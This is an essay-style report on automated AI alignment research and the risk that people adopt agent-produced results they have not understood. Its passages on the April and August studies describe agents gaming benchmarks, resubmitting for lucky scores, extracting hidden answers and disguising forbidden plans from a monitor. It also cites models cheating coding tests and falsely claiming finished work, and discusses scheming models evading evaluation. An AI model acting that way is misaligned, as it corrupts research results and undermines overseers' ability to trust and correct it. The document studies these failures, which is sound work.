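The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. Some found accidental patterns in the data. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others trained many copies of a model and kept the one that scored best by chance, or used the scoring server to work out some of the hidden answers.

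The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions didn't help much unless the limit was extremely low, at around ten over hundreds of hours. With higher limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks. It concludes that people will have to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

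One finding challenges the idea that a good test can decide whether a method works. Machine-learning researchers usually catch a shortcut by testing on data from a different source, where the accidental pattern should disappear. Wen and colleagues found that in mathematics and coding, shortcut methods passed this test too, because the patterns were present in both sources. Anyone reading such a method could have seen at once that it ignored the teacher, but the scores alone did not show this. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, which catches more shortcuts but requires somebody to guess which datasets are different enough.

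### "Alien science"

Wen and colleagues think "alien science" has not arrived yet. The agents' ideas use signals that researchers already work with, such as a model's internal activity or the consistency of its answers, and draw on familiar parts of probability and information theory. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the solutions than they would have spent coming up with them.

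This is the study's most direct support for Leike's claim about checking, though it is the authors' impression and they report no hours. They are also experts in the problem the agents worked on, which they chose partly because a single number could measure success. Still, their impression suggests that the debt from this study was the easier kind, which a qualified person can clear by reading.

They don't expect this to last if developers reward agents only for results. Agents would then produce harder ideas, and science would become "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They therefore suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

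The researchers in the study understood some aspects of the agents' work better than others. They could reproduce the scores and say how each method was meant to work, but they were less able to predict what would happen. Agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and cheated in ways nobody had foreseen.

### Ten faults and 1,601 methods

Anthropic's August 2026 study came closer to ordinary safety training. Chen and colleagues had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods to counter ten faults in small open models. Bowkis and colleagues had warned that agents' errors could go unnoticed on fuzzy tasks, so Chen's team chose faults that existing benchmarks could score.

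For each fault, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is found by multiplying them together and taking a root, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. This discouraged the agents from doing very well on one benchmark while neglecting the others.

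| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the winning method |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
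| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |

The researchers also kept one benchmark per fault hidden from the agents. The top method beat the original model on all ten. The selected methods kept their gains on other models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, with up to 14 billion parameters. They also beat the original model on almost every fault in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents new scenarios and talks to the model for several turns. The Petri results are stronger evidence than the scores in the table because the researchers had not used Petri to choose among these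 methods. This testing is also a clear improvement on April, when the agents had unlimited access to the final test.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

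However, the people had to submit their ideas without trying them, while the agents could run an experiment, see what went wrong and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. The size of the gap also depends on whether averages or best results are compared. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average over several runs, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. The difference between the best results is much smaller, with the agents' method about 20% better than the strongest human proposal. Chen and colleagues see the exercise as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison.

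The researchers also gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 fresh runs, and compared these with 30 runs where agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Agents in both groups had read the same research literature, so the experiment doesn't show that agents could do without human ideas.

### Familiar ideas with unexplained effects

A specialist would have recognized most of what the agents tried. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used another standard approach, training the model to prefer one kind of answer over another. The debt is therefore smaller than a count of 1,601 methods suggests, because someone who understands the published technique already understands much of what hundreds of these methods share.

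The best human and AI ideas against deception both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave when asked plainly. The human proposal cites an earlier experiment on the same small model as evidence about why this should work. Researchers copied internal activity from a plain question into a run where the model was under pressure, and its resistance to pressure rose from 49% to 86%. This suggests that the pressure stops the model from giving a right answer that it still has.

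The agents' version, which used matched pairs of true and false premises, closed 82% of the gap. The agents' explanation is that the pairs teach the model to respond to truth. The score is consistent with that explanation, but also with others. A more direct test would be to train a second model without the matched pairs and see whether it starts contradicting true statements.

Chen and colleagues ran roughly this kind of experiment on sycophancy to find out whether the training data or the training objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) mattered more. When agents could write any data they liked but could train the model only by ordinary imitation of example answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Chen and colleagues then let agents also train the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to each possible next word. This raised the best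 result to 18.7%, compared with 26.4% when agents could use anything.

Much of the remaining difference seems to come from activation steering, which means adjusting a model's internal signals while it runs. The agents used it to push the frozen copy away from sycophancy, and the ordinary model learned to match the copy's cleaner answers. The researchers can therefore say which ingredients produced the gain, which they could not have learned from a score alone. They cannot yet say why matching probabilities works so much better than imitating answers, or why even the best method closed only about a quarter of the gap. They ran each restricted version only once, on one model and one fault, and present the work as a case study.

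Two other experiments tested whether gains on the benchmarks that agents optimise carry over to others. In one, a team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed 69% of the gap on one related benchmark but only 2% on another, and on a third it made the model worse, with a result of −12%. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the original score. When the researchers had agents optimise three jailbreak benchmarks instead, the winning methods produced almost no average improvement on tests that their agents had not optimised. The company in the opening case, which saw a rise from 55 to 90 on one sycophancy benchmark, would do well to try several others.

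The other experiment compared methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Petri rates bad behaviour from 1 to 10, and the original model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, and the winner did no better, at 5.7. On prompt injection, the original model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The paper gives several possible reasons, including that the benchmarks provided no further useful signal or that such small models could not become much safer, but the experiments that would distinguish between these reasons have not been run. A separate audit could detect the safety gains from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle, but moving from the middle to the top may have improved little except the score.

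### Side effects the tests allowed through

A safety method can also damage a model's other abilities, so the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But they tested each ability with only 200 to 300 questions, and rejected a method only if results fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following declined under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers say their check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged. In a later version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), they dropped "reliably" from the title and wrote that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

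Their checks worked better when they foresaw a specific trick. In a longer run, twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model against ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The simplest way to do well in such an audit is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones, so the researchers had decided beforehand to reject any method that did this. The highest-scoring attempt reached 48 on their combined measure but failed that check. The best attempt that passed every check reached 21.6. Without the check, the team would have had a much higher score and a less useful model. The team needed to understand how a model could look safe without being helpful, but not how the rejected method worked.

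### From small models to a successor

Anthropic hopes that AI models will eventually align their stronger successors. In an early trial, it asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of the company's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not invent training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

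The winning solution used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. The small number helps with comprehension debt because a person could read every example in a few days. They would then know what the model was trained on, but not why so little training had such a large effect.

The trial is weaker evidence than it appears from the two percentages. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri audit, so the audit was no longer the independent test it had been in the experiments with small models. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some training on alignment-related data, so the 2,400 examples were not responsible for the whole result. The two models were also close in ability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on an index of general capability. The 65% covers only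 the ten faults the researchers measured. They have not tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which any commercial model would go through.

### Cheating in August

After the April study, Chen and colleagues expected agents to cheat, so they had a monitor check the code in advance, hid the final test data, and had AI models search the record of every attempt afterwards. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it had imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in eight, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group.

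None of the 39 attempts became a winning method, and only one, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its fault. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on tests, since the tests and monitors kept out every known attempt. The count can't include attempts that the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that there were few, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its attempts in its written reasoning, but says future models may not.

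## The case that unabsorbed results make safety assessments overconfident

A company about to release a model needs an estimate, drawn from all the evidence, of how likely the model is to be safe to use, not just a list of methods that raised scores. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment, and argue that automated alignment research could produce assessments that look convincing but are badly wrong, even if no AI intends harm.

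Someone who had absorbed the research could spot several of the errors described, which would be nearly impossible to detect from its conclusions alone.

### Each model helps to assess the next

The plan they examine starts with an agent that is not scheming. Copies of that agent work with human researchers to align a more capable successor, and the research ends in an assessment of it. If the assessment is good enough, the company puts the successor to work, including on assessing the next model. People hand over more of the research with each generation. The hope is that if each increase in ability is small, the current agent will be able to solve each new problem.

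The assessment is an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, given the evidence. That probability has to be low, and it has to be calibrated: if a company gave a 1% risk to each of a hundred models, about one of them would be scheming. The assessment might be a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use), a risk report or one person's judgement. If the next model will also do alignment research, somebody has to estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the model after it.

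This plan could fail if a company whose agents are not scheming believes a favourable safety assessment that is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this case, and set aside the possibilities that an early agent was scheming and sabotaged the research, or that nobody found a way to align the next model.

### Errors inside a single result

Researchers have to judge what their stand-in measures imply about a powerful model. For example, they may experiment on a small model deliberately trained to deceive, and then have to decide how much they can infer about a far larger model that may have learned to deceive by itself. Experts may disagree about this, and if they get it wrong, any assessment that relies on the experiment could be wrong too.

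People also pass their blind spots on to the agents they train. If human judges consistently misjudge some kind of question, an agent trained on their approval will learn to give the answers they like. Training removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Human researchers also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think training pushes agents towards it harder.

They point to models from spring 2026 for signs of this. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The worry is about the same tendency in work where no test exists to expose it.

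Agents may also make mistakes that people don't make. Experienced reviewers look for the mistakes their colleagues tend to make, so they could miss these. The telltale file name that the agent gave its scheming test is trivial to fix once someone sees it, but a subtler leak would be much harder to see. Models can sometimes tell from small clues who wrote a text, so a model might recognise a test from the style of the agent that wrote it, and few reviewers would think to check for that.

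Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence might rest on arguments that people can't follow at all, because they use concepts people lack or patterns an AI has learned from vast amounts of data. People couldn't clear that kind of comprehension debt by reading more. This is the most speculative part of the case, and Wen and colleagues had seen nothing like it in April.

### Ten favourable papers

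An assessment can also be wrong even if every result in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each offering evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten happen to assume that an AI assistant acts out a character the model has selected, so their evidence fails together if that theory is wrong.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that before seeing any research, a team puts the chance of hidden misalignment in its next model at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Agents then deliver ten favourable papers, each of which would on its own halve the odds. If the papers are independent, together they divide the odds by 1,024, leaving odds of 1 to 4,096, or a chance of about 0.02%.

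Suppose all ten papers share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers provide no evidence about the model, because their results would have been favourable whatever the model was like.

Of 10,000 models in this position, 2,000 would be misaligned and 8,000 sound. For simplicity, suppose every sound model gets ten favourable papers. The assumption holds for 1,800 of the misaligned models, and only one in 1,024 of those, or about two, gets ten favourable papers. The assumption is false for the other 200, and all of them get ten favourable papers. That makes about 202 misaligned models with ten favourable papers, alongside 8,000 sound ones, so the chance that such a model is misaligned is 202 in 8,202, or about 2.5%. This is about a hundred times the team's answer.

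| Favourable papers | Chance of misalignment if the papers are independent | Chance if they all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

After the first few papers, more papers of the same kind hardly change the true figure, but they keep making the team's own figure look better.

This can happen even if none of the papers contains a mistake, so checking them one at a time won't help. Rerunning all the experiments would give ten favourable results again. But someone who had absorbed the papers could explain why each result holds, and would notice that all ten explanations rely on the same assumption. They could then test that assumption. If the test cut the chance that it was false from 10% to 1%, the chance of misalignment would fall to about 0.3%, which no number of additional papers could achieve.

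The 2.5% figure applies only if the false assumption makes the papers come out favourable. If it instead made each paper favourable or unfavourable at random, ten favourable papers in a row would be strong evidence that the assumption was true, and the right figure would be about 0.03%. The dangerous assumptions are those that, when false, push every result in the same reassuring direction, such as the assumption that a model behaves the same way when it can tell that researchers are testing it.

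*Probing the Improbable* (2008), which discusses the risk of disaster from particle physics experiments, argues that a scientific risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard assuming that the assessment's main argument is correct. This matters most when the reported risk is tiny. A team that reports a 0.02% risk is implicitly claiming to be almost certain that its argument has no serious flaw, and few teams can justify that much confidence.

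The difference grows when a plan runs over many generations of models. If ten successive models each have a 0.02% chance of being misaligned despite a favourable assessment, the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 0.2%. At 2.5% each, it is about 22%.

### Shared origins and sheer volume

The papers in the example share one assumption, which would be fairly easy to find. In real research, a shared fault could come from more places and be harder to find. Agents may share parameters, training data and the biases of whatever scored them during training. Their human reviewers share biases too, as do people and agents who work within the same framework. Some connections between papers are obvious, such as the use of the same interpretability technique. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a whole group of papers can also be connected when no two of them seem related. Connections can also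 appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, the conclusions of every paper that had treated this as impossible would fail at once.

Shared assumptions are harder to trace when there are more papers. A person can search ten papers for them in about a week, but not ten thousand. A company could ask an agent to choose the few papers that matter most, but then the safety assessment depends on the agent's choice, which somebody has to judge.

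Researchers have measured shared errors between AI models, though on simpler work than alignment research. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two replies was better. They used five open models with two styles of prompt, making ten judges, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors. To convert this into a number of independent judges, they divide the ten judges by 1 + 9 × 0.21, which gives about 3.5. Even a unanimous vote of ten carried no more independent evidence than that. (The figure measures lost information, and doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.)

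The better models shared more of their errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each judged 91–93% of cases correctly, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Asking another company's model for a second opinion may therefore add less than it seems. Adding five weaker, open models to six leading ones roughly doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8, although the three leading models' majority vote was still more accurate.

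*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one large set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. That is roughly double the baseline or more, and the overlap was greater between more accurate models.

Forecasting resembles a safety assessment more closely, because the answer is a probability. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it looks, because when something unlikely happens, every good forecaster is wrong in the same direction, which produces a high correlation even without shared blind spots.

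All three studies compare models with one another or with chance. They don't show that ten AI researchers share more errors than ten human researchers from the same few laboratories, which the argument by Bowkis and colleagues depends on. That seems likely when the AI researchers are copies of one model, but nobody seems to have measured it on alignment research.

A sensible team would also trust AI-written papers less than papers its own people wrote. Suppose it requires two AI-written papers to halve the odds of misalignment. After ten favourable papers with a shared assumption, it would put the chance of misalignment at 0.8%, which is better than 0.02% but still too low. After twenty it would be back at 0.02%, and agents can easily write another ten papers. A very heavy discount would prevent this, but the team would then be ignoring most of what the agents had found. Discounting each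 paper separately is no substitute for knowing which papers rely on the same assumption.

### Why trial and error may not repair the damage

Scientists have often shared mistaken beliefs. In the 19th century, most physicists accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 eventually led them to abandon it. This slow correction was acceptable because the wrong theory harmed nobody in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues add that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test.

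The decisive test of an alignment assessment is using the model. If the assessment was too optimistic, the company finds out from a misaligned model that is already in use and may be able to do serious damage. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by Charlie Griffin for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes this as a feedback problem. Capabilities research has plenty of tasks whose outcomes people can safely observe, and alignment research may lack them.

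How far this argument holds depends on how powerful the model is. A company can learn a lot from the misbehaviour of a model too weak to do lasting harm. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in the models of early 2026 was often easy to catch, because the models often wrote down what they intended or did something obviously deceptive. The problem arises with the first model that could do irreversible harm.

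Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objects to the slogan that people get only one try at alignment. He agrees that at some point a method has to carry over from AIs that can't take control to AIs that can. But he thinks this step is much smaller than the leap from today's models to superintelligence, so people could correct most errors before then. If he is right, trial and error would remove many faults, but not an assumption that holds for every model too weak to do harm and fails for the next one.

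### Judging the work and judging its source

People who can't fully check a piece of work may still have good reason to trust whoever produced it. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between examining an output and examining the process that produced it. For example, a reader judging a string theory textbook can try to follow its claims, or can look into the professors' reputations and the peer review.

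Most judgements combine the two. In his example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because it seems unlikely that Bob could invent a story like that. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent it easily, and the same details would be much weaker evidence.

A team that adopts a result without absorbing it has looked only at its scores and is otherwise trusting the process that produced it. Human colleagues often trust each other's work this way, and they usually have some evidence that the other person is trying to do good research. Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so people may need to examine its output more strictly than a colleague's.

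Carlsmith thinks people can also gather evidence about the process. Suppose they can mark physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third. They can train a model on level one, test it on level two, and use the result to estimate how it will do on level three. Tools that reveal a model's reasoning or motives would also help. A scheming model could defeat the first approach by doing honest work wherever people can mark it, but Carlsmith, like Bowkis and colleagues, first considers models that aren't scheming.

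He also sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields, they can largely check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, such as biology, they have to make vaguer judgements about whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments and mathematics keep correcting those judgements. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and the arguments tend not to end. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check it by calculation and observation.

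Carlsmith regards much of alignment research as normal science with unusually good tools. AI researchers can inspect and alter any part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed, while neuroscientists have limited access to a living brain. He is fairly optimistic about automating such work. But he considers a safety case partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many different experiments into one estimate of risk. A company must act on that estimate before it can find out whether the estimate was right. Agents could therefore produce thousands of sound experiments without making the risk much easier to estimate.

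He is more hopeful about that step than Bowkis and colleagues are, because he expects that automated experiments could test and improve the methods people use to evaluate conceptual work. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reports another of his reasons, that several independent lines of evidence might make a safety case reasonably easy to verify. That would help a great deal, as the table above shows, but somebody has to establish that the lines are independent. Africa expects this sort of work, combining different pieces of evidence to decide how far to trust a model, to be the last that AI takes over.

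### Keeping to problems with objective benchmarks

Chen and colleagues answer the argument in the introduction to Anthropic's August study, writing that in their setting "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

For single results, this is a good answer. An agent can write a persuasive paper about a useless method, and the benchmark will still show no improvement. The pressure on agents to please reviewers matters much less if the reviewers don't award the score.

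Chen and colleagues relied on human judgement earlier, though, when they chose the benchmarks. They read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate before deciding whether to use it. A language model also grades the answers on some of the benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the reviewer that confirmed cases of cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the audits of the small models. A blind spot shared by Claude models could therefore affect a method and several of the checks on it. The benchmarks that use fixed rules give some protection, and nothing in the results suggests that a shared blind spot affected them.

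Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are stand-ins for what a model would do in use, and that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Agents have no test to optimise against when a fault is new, or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built one. Other faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and finding them could require many long and costly runs.

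Objective benchmarks also don't solve the problem of combining results. If ten scores improve, a company still has to decide what they jointly imply about its next model, and no benchmark can score that decision in advance. The company could avoid the decision only by limiting automated research to well-understood faults and having people judge everything else, which would be safer but would give up much of the speed that made automation attractive.

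### The same faults in human research

The points above about shared assumptions also apply to people, as the aether shows, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that human alignment research contains undetected errors. But they argue that errors in automated research will probably be harder to find. They say only that AI-made research could end up with more errors after human review than equivalent human work.

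Shah compares AI-driven alignment research to hiring. A manager wants to hire competent people, including people more competent than the manager, but risks hiring someone whose work looks good only because the manager can't evaluate it. Organisations deal with this risk all the time. Shah grants that it is more severe with AI, but doesn't think this makes the problem fundamentally different.

One commenter replied that the new employee would come as ten thousand copies, each thinking fifty times faster than everybody else, and would sometimes cheat on assignments and claim to have finished work it hadn't done. Shah answered that human employees mislead their managers too, and are simply better at not getting caught. Large companies and governments already run on far more people than anyone at the top can supervise. If these were the only problems with automated alignment research, he would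 be optimistic enough to go and work on something else. (He doesn't think they are, and says the evidence so far should not reassure anyone much about scheming.)

The comparison with hiring is a good argument that undetected errors are not peculiar to AI, but it is weaker on whether those errors are correlated. A hundred people hired by a company come from different places and make different mistakes, and some of them will question what the others take for granted. A hundred copies of one agent may all make the same mistakes and leave the same assumptions unquestioned. Human researchers also absorb their own results as they produce them, so if a company employs ten people to write the ten papers, they can say what the papers assume, but there may be nobody who can if agents write them.

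### Splitting the question into checkable parts

People can often judge the parts of a question when they can't judge the whole. In debate, a long-standing proposal, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and a person decides who won. The debaters keep narrowing the dispute until it depends on a single point that the person can check.

An AI can build a long argument containing a mistake that even an honest opponent can't locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a new debate protocol that handles such arguments when a question has a "sufficiently stable" breakdown into parts, meaning roughly that small errors about the parts don't grow into a large error about the whole. The protocol's guarantees hold even in the worst case, and the paper proves that no protocol can do better without assuming more about the human judgements involved. An earlier protocol handled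 the same class of questions with weaker guarantees, so the new one makes debate more dependable on those questions but doesn't extend it to others.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety assessments can be split entirely into parts that don't call for judgement. Experts may disagree, for example, about how relevant an experiment on a small deceptive model is to a large one. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether this is true of alignment research is an open question. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt. He doesn't expect a large team of ordinary online workers to evaluate new research in string theory successfully, no matter how finely the research is divided or how many AI debates they listen to.

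Putting the parts back together is harder still. In an ordinary debate, the conclusion follows logically if every part is correct, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another. Suppose ten people each check one of the ten papers and correctly report that it is sound. Nobody has checked whether the papers share an assumption, because checking a single paper doesn't answer that question. The company could add it as an eleventh question, but whoever answers it needs to know what all ten papers rely on.

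Safety engineers have worked on this problem longer than AI researchers have. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to calculate confidence in a structured safety argument that accounts for how far its claims depend on one another, but a person still has to find those dependencies. Even if the claims are independent, an argument that needs ten of them to be true, each with a 95% chance, has only about a 60% chance of holding. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse and conjectures that high confidence in its basic claims would be very hard to reach. It suggests that several different arguments for the same conclusion might do better than one argument with many necessary steps.

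A company could also test the person who signs the assessment. A good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system, since they could hardly have written it otherwise. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that this no longer follows when AI drafts the documents and everyone is in a hurry. They propose that decision-makers state that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and then pass tests to show it. Decision-makers would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but nobody has yet taken the tests they wrote for its decision-maker.

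## The case for slowing production or using a predictor instead of agents

A decision-maker who fails such a test may just need more time. In autumn 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic argued that AI companies should slow down. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a larger change, in which researchers would get answers from a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. Both proposals would affect comprehension debt, though neither is mainly about it.

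### What the extra time is for

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling its models at full speed for much longer. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he wants governments to coordinate.

Much of Pachocki's essay is about how little people understand AI. He compares studying AI models to neuroscience, where researchers find small mechanisms but can't fully describe how the whole works. OpenAI's large training runs are experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them, and the results get harder to interpret as the models improve. He wants companies to slow down as needed to build confidence in alignment and monitoring, though he doesn't ask them to wait until people understand their models. He thinks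 a satisfactory theory of how models behave in unfamiliar situations is unlikely soon, at least without help from more powerful AI, so for now he puts more weight on testing.

Pachocki also wants people to remain part of the process as AI increasingly improves itself. He doesn't say how much of the research they would have to understand, and he doesn't mention a backlog of unread results.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does give human understanding as a reason to pace AI development. In September, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that self-improving AI could outrun "our ability to understand and control these systems". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described the extreme case he wants to prevent, a chain of models that build their own successors "without any human intervention and understanding". Both passages are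 about people understanding AI systems and how companies build them, rather than absorbing a large volume of research findings.

Neither Pachocki nor Amodei wants less automated alignment research. Pachocki wants increasingly automated research to focus on new alignment methods and theories. Amodei calls current models a gold mine of insight into how to build AI well, and thinks another year or two of alignment research on them could greatly reduce the risk. Their slowdown would give alignment research time to catch up with capabilities, but if agents do most of that research, people will have more to read.

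### How much reading a delay buys

Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends legislation that would require every leading company to wait longer, initially 60 to 90 days.

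The illustrative research group from earlier has 20 researchers, who absorb 40 results a week and adopt 60, so after half a year it has a backlog of 520. How much a delay helps depends on whether the group keeps adopting results during it.

| Length of delay | Results the group absorbs | Backlog if it stops adopting | Backlog if it keeps adopting 60 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 80 | 440 | 560 |
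| Six weeks | 240 | 280 | 640 |
| 60 days | about 343 | about 177 | about 691 |
| 90 days | about 514 | about 6 | about 777 |

The longest wait Amodei recommends would nearly clear the backlog, but only if the group adopted no new results for three months. If it carried on as before, it would fall 20 results further behind with each extra week.

Anthropic's waiting period might well increase the supply of alignment results, and it does not require anyone to stop adopting them. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the restriction exempts security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared a model for internal use. For two weeks, agents running the company's strongest model could therefore work on alignment but not on capabilities.

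A delay in training also postpones the danger by much less than the length of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland adds that the project's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay. In two to three days, the illustrative group could absorb between 11 and 17 results.

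The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it in place while AI was taking over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse than the new one, and conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the year or two he hopes for. In one year, the illustrative group could absorb 2,080 results, four times its backlog.

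Some critics want AI development to slow much more. Olle Häggström had compared it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years.

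### Adopting less, or reading more

A company that wants less comprehension debt can limit how many results it adopts instead of delaying a model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. Those people could adopt no more results each week than they had absorbed the week before. The backlog would then stop growing, however many experiments the agents ran. Storey gives software teams similar advice.

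Limiting adoption would leave good safety methods unused while capabilities kept advancing, which is Hobbhahn's objection to waiting. A limit is therefore easier to defend if capabilities slow down too, and this is probably the best reason for someone worried about comprehension debt to support Amodei and Pachocki.

More readers would also help. Anthropic is moving over 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, Mathur reports. If the illustrative group gained ten researchers who each absorbed two results a week, it would absorb 60 a week and the backlog would stop growing. With thirty more, it would clear the backlog in 13 weeks without adopting fewer results. But Anthropic is moving these people to several kinds of work, including fixing security flaws, and there is no sign that it wants them to study agents' findings. Those from other specialities would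 also need time to learn the field.

### Rivals who do not wait

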